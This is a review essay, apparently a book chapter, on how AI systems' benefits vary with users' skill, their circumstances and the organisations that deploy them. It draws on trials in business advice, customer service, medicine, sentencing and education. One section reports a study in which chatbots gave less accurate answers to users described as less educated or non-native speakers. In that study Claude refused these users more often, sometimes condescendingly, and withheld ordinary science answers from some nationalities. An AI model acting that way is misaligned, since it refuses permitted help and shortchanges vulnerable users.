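Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to judgement. This is plausible, but they randomised access to the adviser, not judgement, and owners with higher profits also had more money to try things. Buying a backup power supply, for example, takes cash up front, while cutting a price doesn't. But the weaker owners also spent more on advertising, so a shortage of cash can't be the whole explanation. Familiarity with chatbots doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the researchers found no sign that the effect depended on whether an owner had used ChatGPT before.

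The adviser's design made choosing well more important. It was instructed to answer each question with three to five pieces of advice, and the owner had to decide which to follow. She could also have ignored them all, and she kept every option she had before the trial. An additional resource can therefore leave a person worse off without removing any of her options, if she cannot tell which advice fits her case.

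### Suggestions for customer-service staff

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) found the opposite pattern. The study covered 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. From late 2020 the company introduced an assistant, built on a version of OpenAI's GPT, that suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Staff could use, edit or ignore its suggestions. Members of the same team got access at different times, so the researchers could compare people who already had the assistant with people who did not.

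Access to the AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled fifth of the staff solved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before and the quality of their chats fell slightly. People two months into the job who had the assistant did as well as people with more than six months' experience who didn't. Managers chose who got access first, which gives weaker evidence than random assignment would. The researchers checked whether the weak performers were just recovering from a bad spell. They found no strong sign of this, and output rose at all skill levels.

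*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a randomised trial of 5,940 customer-service workers at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them had an assistant, based on Alibaba's Qwen models, that proposed a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. The assistant raised customer ratings by an estimated 0.81 points on a five-point scale for the workers whom customers had rated lowest. It lowered ratings by an estimated 0.28 points for the top-rated fifth, whose customers also came back slightly more often with the same problem.

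Both estimates may be too large. The lowest group's average rating rose by 0.80 with the assistant, from 2.18 to 2.98, and all of that rise is counted as the assistant's effect. But people selected for a bad month usually do better the next month anyway, and people selected for a good month usually do worse. The chat logs provide separate evidence that the top group's work did suffer. When these workers used the assistant, they took 9% longer to reply and spent about 27% more time in other customers' chats, though the second figure is statistically weak. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant encouraged them to handle more conversations at once.

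### Open advice and narrow tasks

Otis and colleagues attribute the contrast to the kind of task. Staff can send a suggested reply almost unchanged, so even an unskilled worker benefits. Running a business involves deciding which problem to tackle and which advice applies, so the researchers argue that AI makes the user's own judgement matter more.

The details of the systems support this. The software company's assistant was trained on chats by the company's best staff, who did the same job for the same customers. It therefore offered novices what an expert might have written, and offered experts something close to their own methods. It made no suggestion when it had too little relevant training data. The Kenyan adviser had some information about small businesses in the country but no comparable record of what had worked for a particular car wash, and it gave several suggestions regardless.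 Mistakes in its advice were also harder to notice. A support worker sees within minutes that a reply has annoyed a customer, whereas the cost of a bad price cut may take weeks to show up in the accounts.

Still, a narrow task is not enough. Bean's participants had a fairly narrow one, identifying a medical condition, and the chatbots did not help them. They had to supply the facts themselves and could leave out details they didn't know mattered, whereas the customer-service assistants read the customer's messages directly. AI seems most likely to narrow gaps when it both gets the facts without the user's help and produces something the user can apply with little change. This also fits the Kenyan trial, where neither condition held, but it is an inference from a handful of studies that differ in many other ways.

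Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, offer another way to reconcile the results by treating skill at a task as separate from skill at working with AI. They analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person worked alone and then with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. People's scores rose by an estimated 24 points with GPT-4o and 16 points with Llama, even though Llama was worse at the questions than they were.

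With AI, the gap between people who were good and bad at the questions shrank by about 59%, but the people who did best alone were not always the ones who did best with AI. In the part of the sample where solo skill was measured most precisely, the correlation between the two skills was 0.64 and could plausibly have been as high as 0.79. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one skill that the other predicts, and 0.79 squared is about 0.62, so solo skill did not predict at least 38% of the variation in skill at working with AI. People whose messages showed a better grasp of what the AI knew did better with it, but no better alone.

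An AI system can therefore make up for a lack of one kind of skill and give more help to users who have another. Using suggested replies in a chat window takes little of the second kind, but using a business adviser that waits for questions takes a lot. Being able to talk with the AI also seems to help. Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to older data on 1,621 people, some of whom received an AI's advice with an explanation but could not talk to it. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. In the conversational data, people improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve alone.

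### Answers that depend on who asks

In these cases a user's skill affected what she got out of the system. The system may also respond to the user's characteristics. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B the same multiple-choice questions, changing only the short biography of the supposed user that came before each question. Of the questions, 817 dealt with common misconceptions and 1,000 with school science.

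On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native English speaker. The effect was smaller on the science questions, where GPT-4's drop was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell most for users with both traits. Claude refused to answer these users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it had no biography, while the other two models showed no such increase. By the researchers' count, about 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users contained condescending or mocking language. Claude also withheld answers about subjects such as anatomy and nuclear power from less educated Iranian or Russian users, though it answered the same questions for others.

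In the health example, everyone received the same resource, and their characteristics affected only how well they could use it. Here, a person's education or fluency also changes the resource itself. Someone with little schooling is more likely to get a wrong answer and less likely to notice that it is wrong.

No real users took part, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues admit that the biographies they generated were caricatures. Few people tell a chatbot their life story at the outset, but systems that remember earlier conversations can build up a similar picture over time, and the researchers saw ChatGPT's memory feature as a reason for concern. Their experiment does not show how large the effect would be for real users, or whether it persists in the models that have replaced the three they tested.

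The language a person uses can affect how well a model performs, even when the model is told nothing about them. In *Skill Issue* (2026), small versions of the Gemma, Qwen and Ministral models played games such as Nim and Kuhn poker in different languages. All three did best on average in English, and Hebrew was consistently among the weakest languages, although the rules of Nim are the same in every language. Performance varied most across languages for Qwen and comparatively little for Gemma. These models have about four billion parameters, and the far larger models behind the leading chatbots may perform more evenly across languages.

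Users of a translation tool have to know when to trust it. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tracked how people learned where a speech-translation system went wrong. People with an intermediate knowledge of the original language improved fastest, while those with only a basic knowledge, who depend on the translation most, struggled to learn the pattern of errors at all. In the software company, by contrast, the assistant improved the English of the least fluent staff most. They knew the customer's language well enough to use a suggested sentence, even if they could not have written it.

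### Better models and agents that act for the user

Most of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and the assistant at the software company was even older, so models of late 2026 may not produce the same numbers. In Bean's study, the models already recognised the conditions in 94.9% of the scenarios, so more medical knowledge could have added little. The results suggest that users could have benefited much more from a model that asked about missing symptoms and made its conclusion hard to overlook.

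Some of this depends on the system's design, not the model's strength. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a chatbot that had minimal instructions with two versions of an agent that followed structured steps to prepare people for a doctor's appointment. Google's health app offered the study to 5,960 adults in the United States. Clinicians judged the structured conversations more comprehensive, better suited to each patient's health, and equally safe. Participants who had the structured conversations were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. The survey came immediately after the conversation, so it doesn't show that the appointments went better. But the agent did take over some of the work of deciding what to discuss, which people like Bean's participants probably struggle with.

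An AI agent that acts for its user could take over still more, such as finding a flat, comparing contracts or bargaining over a price without asking for approval at each step. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this in a market where AI agents bought and sold real possessions for 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then did all the bargaining. In two of the four runs, people were randomly assigned an agent that used either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

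In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had participants write instructions for AI agents that negotiated over a used Toyota, with a possible price between $18,000 and $22,000. Everyone had the same goal, to capture as much of the $4,000 as possible, and could test the instructions as often as they liked. Results still varied at least as much as they did when people bargained in person. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, and better models made little difference. The abstract calls the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and suggests that it may become a new source of inequality.

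*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), a study of a contest between AI negotiators, also found that the wording of instructions affected results. Agents that people had instructed to be warm tended to get better outcomes, and dominant agents tended to claim more of the value in the deals they made.

The two experiments' results may differ partly because the participants prepared differently. Anthropic's participants answered an interviewer's questions, and their answers supplied the instructions. Participants in the car experiment saw examples of good and bad instructions but had to write the negotiating strategy themselves. An interview may therefore remove much of the need for machine fluency, just as the structured agent helped patients prepare. This is a guess, because the experiments also differed in the models, the goods and the number of people. Repeating the car experiment and interviewing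 half the participants could test it.

Even with an interview, the user has to set goals and check results. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, a detail he could presumably have provided if asked. Checking results was harder. Participants rated deals made by Opus and Haiku as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is neutral. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, only 17 preferred what Opus got them, a split that could easily arise by chance. Users' own bargaining skill no longer mattered much, but hardly any of them could tell a good agent from a poor one by its results.

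When agents do the work, how much users benefit may also depend on their money rather than their skill, since better agents will probably cost more. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) uses its title term for gaps in power and opportunity that come from unequal access to agents or unequal agent quality. Proposed remedies include a basic agent service for everyone and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar strength. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) considers an easy solution unlikely, but also expects agents to reduce some existing inequalities, particularly the power that online platforms hold over their users. Even a mediocre agent may help a person who bargains badly and has no one to help her.

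### What the experiments measured

None of these studies measured a whole capability set, and some measured resources, in Sen's sense, rather than functionings. Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured model performance under different descriptions of a user, and *Skill Issue* measured it in different languages. Otis and colleagues measured revenue and profit, and Anthropic and Imas measured the terms of deals.

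The customer-service studies come closer to measuring capability, because doing one's job well is a functioning, but they don't establish whether the workers had better options afterwards. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual wages, though they found that customers became more polite and fewer of the newer workers left.

Bean's trial and the data that Riedl and Weidmann used come closest to testing capability. In both cases, researchers gave people a task and recorded whether they could do it with the help available, so failure was less likely to mean that someone had chosen to do something else. Even so, a participant assigned a fictional illness has less reason to keep asking questions than a patient in pain, and may be able to achieve more than their score suggests.

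The weaker owners in Kenya made less money, but we can't tell from the figures whether they could have made better use of the same advice. A further trial could provide some of them with someone to go through the suggestions with, and others with a small grant. If the conversations helped and the grants didn't, poor judgement would be the more likely obstacle. If only the grants helped, the owners probably knew which ideas were good but couldn't afford to carry them out.

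## Why results change with the organisation and place of use

Two equally skilled people can get different results from the same AI system because they work in different organisations or live in different places. The social and environmental conversion factors that cause these differences include workplace rules, training, lighting, internet connections and the distance to a hospital.

When an AI system works less well in a new place, the model may be less accurate there, or people may use it differently, perhaps by ignoring its warnings. Even an accurate model used as intended may not help if local conditions block the benefit, as when a patient has no way to get to the hospital that could treat her. Lower accuracy is a fault in the resource itself, while the other two problems are failures of conversion, though one deployment can have all three.

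An organisation can check accuracy in advance by testing the model on local data. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes such a test of several eye-screening systems in India. Depending on the system, they caught between 59.7% and 97.7% of cases and correctly cleared between 14% and 96% of healthy cases. A health service could use these results to reject the worst systems before using them on patients. But it would not know what nurses would do with the results, or whether patients could travel for treatment.

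### Spending as a stand-in for need

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of a widely used American algorithm that estimated patients' health risks. The algorithm did not use race, yet it rated Black patients as healthier than White patients who were equally sick. It used spending on health care as a stand-in for health risk, and it appeared to predict spending equally well for both groups.

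In an invented example, two women have the same heart disease. One has insurance through a full-time job and lives near a hospital, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other has no insurance and sees a doctor only in emergencies, so her care costs $5,000. An algorithm that uses predicted cost to measure health could predict both sums to the dollar and still rate the second woman as much healthier. If a hospital offers extra nursing only to patients with a predicted cost above $10,000, she won't get it, because she has had too little care.

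Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, describe access to health care as a conversion factor that depends on others, such as a full-time job, insurance, a stable income and a home near a clinic. They argue that the designers of the algorithm they discuss assumed everyone had the same access, so it worked well only for people who had it. Their audit procedure for AI systems is based on identifying which conversion factors the designers assume people need in order to benefit. For example, a company might use AI to choose which patients with diabetes should receive specially prepared meals. If the system's designers assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave, the meals may be useless to patients in insecure housing.

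Ratti and Graves ask their question about "end users", which doesn't quite fit the Obermeyer case, where the algorithm's users made judgements about patients, who did not use it themselves. The question is more useful if it also covers people who are subject to a system.

Poor accuracy fits this case best of the three explanations, because the algorithm was wrong about who was ill. But unequal access to care caused the error by making spending a less reliable sign of illness for some patients. A hospital that checked the algorithm against its own spending records would have found nothing wrong. Local testing reveals this kind of fault only if the testers compare the scores with a direct measure of illness, such as each patient's number of chronic conditions.

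### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if the damage isn't caught early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google's system had identified signs of retinal damage with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle return a result in under ten minutes, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

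Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that tried Google's system. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject low-quality images, and it rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' photographs. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or an understanding employer. Several clinics also had slow internet connections, which delayed uploads to Google's servers. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only 10 of them in the first two hours.

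An accuracy figure for readable photographs leaves out the rejected ones. If the system rejects 20 of every 100 photographs and reads 90% of the rest correctly, only 72 patients get a correct result. A test on photographs from the clinics would have revealed this if the testers had counted rejections as well as errors, so the problem lies partly in the system's performance. However, the effect of a rejection on the patient depends on the surroundings. It might mean an extra half-hour in a hospital with an eye doctor on site, but it could mean a lost day's work for a patient in one of these clinics.

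The researchers saved some patients an unnecessary journey without changing the model. As Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, they had eye specialists review the rejected photographs and the patients' records first, instead of referring all these patients automatically.

Larger studies have since confirmed that the model works well outside the laboratory. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) covers 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system had an overall accuracy of 94.7% and caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while specialists who checked the same images caught 84.8%. Poor accuracy therefore does not explain what went wrong in the clinics.

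Google's system still rejects many photographs. It has screened more than 600,000 people in southern India, and Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a sample of 4,537 of them in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*. The system detected 97% of severe cases in readable photographs, but it called 20.9% of the photographs unreadable, compared with 13.1% for human specialists. It rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60 and 14.9% from younger people, possibly because older patients' eyes are cloudier and their pupils widen less. The programme refers anyone whose photograph is unreadable, and every patient in the sample with severe disease got a referral. However, older people must make more of the extra visits that result.

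A referral helps only if the patient keeps the appointment. Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026), in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, pooled six studies and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI-assisted screening as after the usual arrangements. The results varied widely, and two of the American studies compared patients whom the AI had selected for referral with patients sent for a routine examination without screening. Knowing that a test has found a problem is a good reason to attend, whether a person or an AI read the photograph.

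A Rwandan trial in the same review gives clearer evidence, because an AI system judged every patient's photographs. Of the patients who needed a referral, 136 were told immediately and 139 were told three to five days later, after a person had also graded the photographs. In the first group 51.5% went to their appointment, compared with 39.6% in the second. Nearly half of those told immediately still did not go, but the difference between the groups suggests that the timing of a result matters even when its content is the same. That difference is only just statistically significant.

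Leigh and colleagues also describe a 2025 study of Google's system in Thailand, in which 58.3% of the images were unreadable. Staff did not use drops to widen patients' pupils during the first three months. Among patients with a referral, 89.1% attended when the clinic used the AI and sent text reminders. The review gives two figures for attendance without them, 70.9% and 77.3%, and treats the difference as statistically insignificant. Even if the improvement is real, the reminders may have caused it rather than the AI.

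### A second opinion in Nairobi

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship but is not a doctor. Penda's AI Consult, built on GPT-4o, checks the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red alert but may overrule it. An earlier version gave advice only when an officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits.

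*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the new version of the decision-support tool to a random half of the clinical officers in each clinic. Doctors who did not know which officers had the new version then rated the records of 5,666 visits. OpenAI paid for the study, and its authors included staff of OpenAI and Penda.

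The tool reduced errors much less in the first month than in the next seven weeks. The figures below are the percentage reductions in errors among officers with the tool, compared with colleagues without it.

| Type of error | First month | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

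The first month's reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors are small enough to be due to chance. For the later period, the published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%. Many errors remained even when the tool was working well. The doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error, so these percentages are less certain than the direction of the change.

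Penda's managers could see that officers were not acting on the software's alerts. The software also ran in the background for officers who could not see its alerts, so the managers could compare the two groups. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, although the managers judged the alerts to be generally good. When they watched officers at work, they found that the software often responded too slowly. Some officers also wrote up their notes late, so a warning about a prescription might appear after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

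Penda rewrote the software to respond in under three seconds on average and coached officers to write their notes during the visit. It appointed respected colleagues in each clinic to help others use the tool, and showed officers how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. By the end of the study, the share of alerts left unresolved was 20% for officers with the tool and still 40% for those without it, but the reduction in testing errors was no larger than before. Because Penda made several changes at once while officers were also gaining experience, we can't tell from the study which change mattered most.

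During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The advice would have passed an accuracy test, but officers could not always see red alerts at that stage, and nobody could establish whether this officer had seen them.

Korom and colleagues found no significant difference in how patients felt roughly a week later. Of those treated by officers with the tool, 3.8% said they were no better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) soon followed with a trial designed around patient outcomes, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which randomised 103 officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control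 group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, but the confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The trial does not show that patients recovered better, although a modest benefit remains possible.

The officers' work improved. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had the tool. Other experts judged 92% of the advice in 1,000 red alerts to be at least mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officer's decision unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial included no extra incentives to use the tool.

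These figures suggest that the main weakness was how officers used the advice rather than how accurate it was. A better model than GPT-4o might have corrected the 8% of advice that was unsound, but that alone would not have made officers act on the 92% that was already sound.

Obstacles also seem to arise after the consultation. Among the roughly 2,900 patients in each group with data on diabetes risk, about half were at risk, but only 5% to 6% of those at risk were tested. Penda's clinics have their own laboratories, so distance is an unlikely reason, though cost or habit could be. In a Michigan Public (2026) report on the tool, one officer credited it with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. The child benefited because she could refer him to a specialist, who confirmed the problem and started treatment.

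Poor uptake or missing services may not have caused the disappointing result. About 98% of patients in each group avoided treatment failure, which left little room for improvement, and 14 days is too short to see most of the benefit of finding diabetes or high blood pressure. Penda was also auditing its officers' work already. The same tool might help more in a clinic with lower standards, or less in one without Penda's computers and managers.

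### Risk scores in Virginia courts

In the early 2000s Virginia began giving judges a score that estimated how likely certain offenders were to commit another crime. For nonviolent offenders, a low score came with a recommendation against jail or prison, but the judge could ignore it. Studies of other algorithms had raised hopes for such tools. In a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, letting an algorithm decide who stayed in jail before trial reduced crime by up to 24% without jailing more people.

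Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, examined how risk scores affected sentencing when judges kept the final decision. They compared nonviolent offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for a recommendation against incarceration. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people with the recommendation avoided incarceration.

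The researchers then compared offenders who were eligible for a score with those who were not, before and after the change. Total incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again report no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

Judges consistently departed from the advice by treating young defendants more leniently than it recommended. Age counts heavily in the score because young people reoffend more often, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they regard young offenders as less culpable. After courts began using the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, it rose by 15 points.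 Young defendants' sentences lengthened by 12% relative to older defendants', compared with 53% in the simulation.

Whether the judges' departures from the scores were a failure depends on the aim. They limited what the scores could do to prevent crime, but they also kept some young people out of prison. Many other capabilities depend on being free to move about, work and see one's family. The 2024 simulations show a similar conflict, since strict adherence to the scores would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

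Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores widened racial disparities across the state, but disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the scores. One reason was that Black defendants had higher scores on average. Another was that judges were more likely to use their discretion to be lenient with White defendants who had high scores than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

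The tool's limited accuracy may also have contributed. Even under ideal conditions, its predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, and a new instrument the researchers built did little better. Future crime is hard to predict anywhere, not only in Virginia. The scores could still sort many defendants by risk, but judges may already have known much of this. Stevenson and Doleac also considered whether prison made high-risk people more likely to reoffend, which would have cancelled out the benefit of locking them up. They found no sign that it did in up to seven years of data.

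In an earlier brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) wrote that the effects of such tools "depend crucially on how judges use them". Virginia's risk scores for sex offenders are an example. The state designed them only to permit longer sentences for people at high risk, yet incarceration rates and sentence lengths fell overall after their introduction. Sentences rose for high scorers but fell by more for low scorers. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges politically. A judge can face a public outcry when someone they released commits another crime, and a low score lets them point to an official assessment that the risk was low.

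## What people can still do when the AI system is taken away

If Virginia had withdrawn its risk scores, judges could have gone on sentencing as they had before, but someone who has only ever done a task with an AI system may have no earlier method to return to. Her good results with the system don't show whether she could do the task without it, because they are a functioning, something she achieved with help. Her capability also depends on when the help is available and what she could do without it.

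In London and Heidari's terms, an AI system adds to a person's resources, x, but over time her own skill, part of c, may grow, stand still or decline. A single day's results don't show which. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a "stock-formation gap", in which records of AI use mostly show people using skills they already have and give little evidence of whether they are forming new ones. Experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper concludes only that existing data could easily fail to show AI eroding learning at large, not that this is happening.

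### Practice marks and exam marks

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised, then took an exam on similar problems without help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, or GPT Tutor, a version instructed to give hints and withhold the answer. The school had assigned students to their ordinary classes at random, so the groups were comparable.

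The table adds the estimated effect of each chatbot to the average mark, out of 100, of the students who had neither.

| Help during practice | Practice mark | Exam mark |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice marks by 48% but lowered exam marks by 17%. The tutor version more than doubled practice marks, yet its users did no better on the exam than students who had practised with books. Both chatbots narrowed the gap between strong and weak students during practice, but the gap returned in the exam.

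GPT Base was often wrong. Students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent it repeatedly for each problem, the chatbot answered correctly only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues think the harm came from students copying answers and missing the practice, because there was little sign that students did especially badly on exam problems matching the ones GPT Base got wrong. GPT Tutor avoided most of the harm. Its instructions included the correct solutions and told it to give only hints, but the trial can't show how much each change contributed. The researchers later retitled their paper *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which describes the result better.

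The exam came straight after practice, so it measured what students learned from one lesson. They failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had. Not every plain code or text generator has this effect. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) found that beginners who had learned programming with OpenAI's Codex did about as well without it as beginners who had never had it. They did slightly better a week later, though that difference could be due to chance.

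### Programmers and a new library

Adults who learn on the job face a similar choice between finishing a task and understanding it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Everyone could search the web, and a randomly selected half also had a GPT-4o-based assistant that could write the complete solution. All the programmers then took a quiz without AI.

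Programmers with the AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, though this difference could be due to chance. Everyone in the AI group completed the second task, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time, so a manager looking only at finished work would have preferred the AI group.

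The gap was widest on debugging, or finding and explaining faults in code. Programmers without AI typically had to resolve three errors during the tasks, while those with AI ran into one. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four who had it write everything were the fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz. Another four, who kept asking it to fix or check their code, took the longest and averaged 24%. Seven who wrote the code themselves and asked only about concepts averaged 65%, almost as much as the group without AI.

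These subgroups are tiny, and their members chose how to use the assistant, so the seven may have been keener to learn. Engineer's Codex also criticises the size of the subgroups and adds that the quiz left out writing code, the task AI helps with most. It doubts that a 35-minute tutorial can show much about skill, which is a fair complaint about the title, since real skill takes months to build. The randomised comparison still shows that people can finish the same work and understand it less.

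Larger experiments show the same pattern, with smaller effects. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems, gave some of them a GPT-5 assistant that already had each answer, and then removed it without warning. In the better-controlled of their two fraction experiments, with 585 people, those who had lost the assistant solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those who never had it. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%, though here too people chose how to use the assistant. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles, and that people asked for help more often when it was cheaper.

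People are unlikely to forget how to add fractions after ten minutes with a chatbot. Participants could skip problems without penalty, and in Liu's first experiment those who had lost the assistant skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for the others. In the second experiment, the difference was smaller and could be chance. Some participants could probably have solved the problems they skipped, in which case they still had the capability and chose not to use it. The worry is that if giving up becomes a habit, people will stop practising and may lose the capability as well.

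Long-term evidence is scarcer. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower skill growth for most users, but not for those who also appeared on the rosters of elite contests. Users chose for themselves whether to use AI, so slow learners may have turned to it because they were struggling.

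### Polish doctors with the software switched off

AI may also weaken skills that people already have. In late 2021, four endoscopy centres in Poland introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and they used it on some days but not others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

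This is an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not fully adjust for why patients had come, because the reason was missing in more than a third of cases. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start, as expected if those earlier figures had been partly luck.

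The results for examinations *with* AI make the study harder to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these, compared with 28.4% of unaided examinations before the software arrived, although that drop could be chance. In earlier randomised trials, such software had raised detection by about 8 percentage points, so if the doctors had lost only some of their unaided skill, one would expect the AI-assisted rate to be above 28.4%. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, the doctors were busier, or they had begun to search less carefully even with the software on.

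Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors come to rely too much on AI, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when using it. They also point out that if exposure to AI makes doctors worse without it, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI will overstate its benefit. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect and that there is no established remedy for deskilling. For now, the study is weak evidence of how much skill doctors lose, though it gives good reason to run a randomised trial.

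### Why calculators are a good reply

Few people can work out a square root by hand, and hardly anyone is worse off for it. Some argue that, similarly, losing a skill to an AI system does not reduce a person's capability if the system is always available.

The capability approach has never required people to do things unaided. A woman who gets to work in a wheelchair has the capability to get to work. In Nussbaum's terms, the programmer who relies on AI has less internal capability, but her combined capability, which also depends on her external circumstances, may be intact or larger. Some people would lose skills even without AI. London and Heidari describe an older adult in the early stages of cognitive decline who finds it hard to plan meals and avoid buying the same things twice. An AI system that takes over these tasks helps her stay independent, and it would be perverse to withhold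 it so that she can practise.

Sometimes people value the skill itself. London and Heidari observe that cooking may be a creative pleasure for one person and a chore for another. If both forget how to cook but always have good meals, only the first has lost something she cared about.

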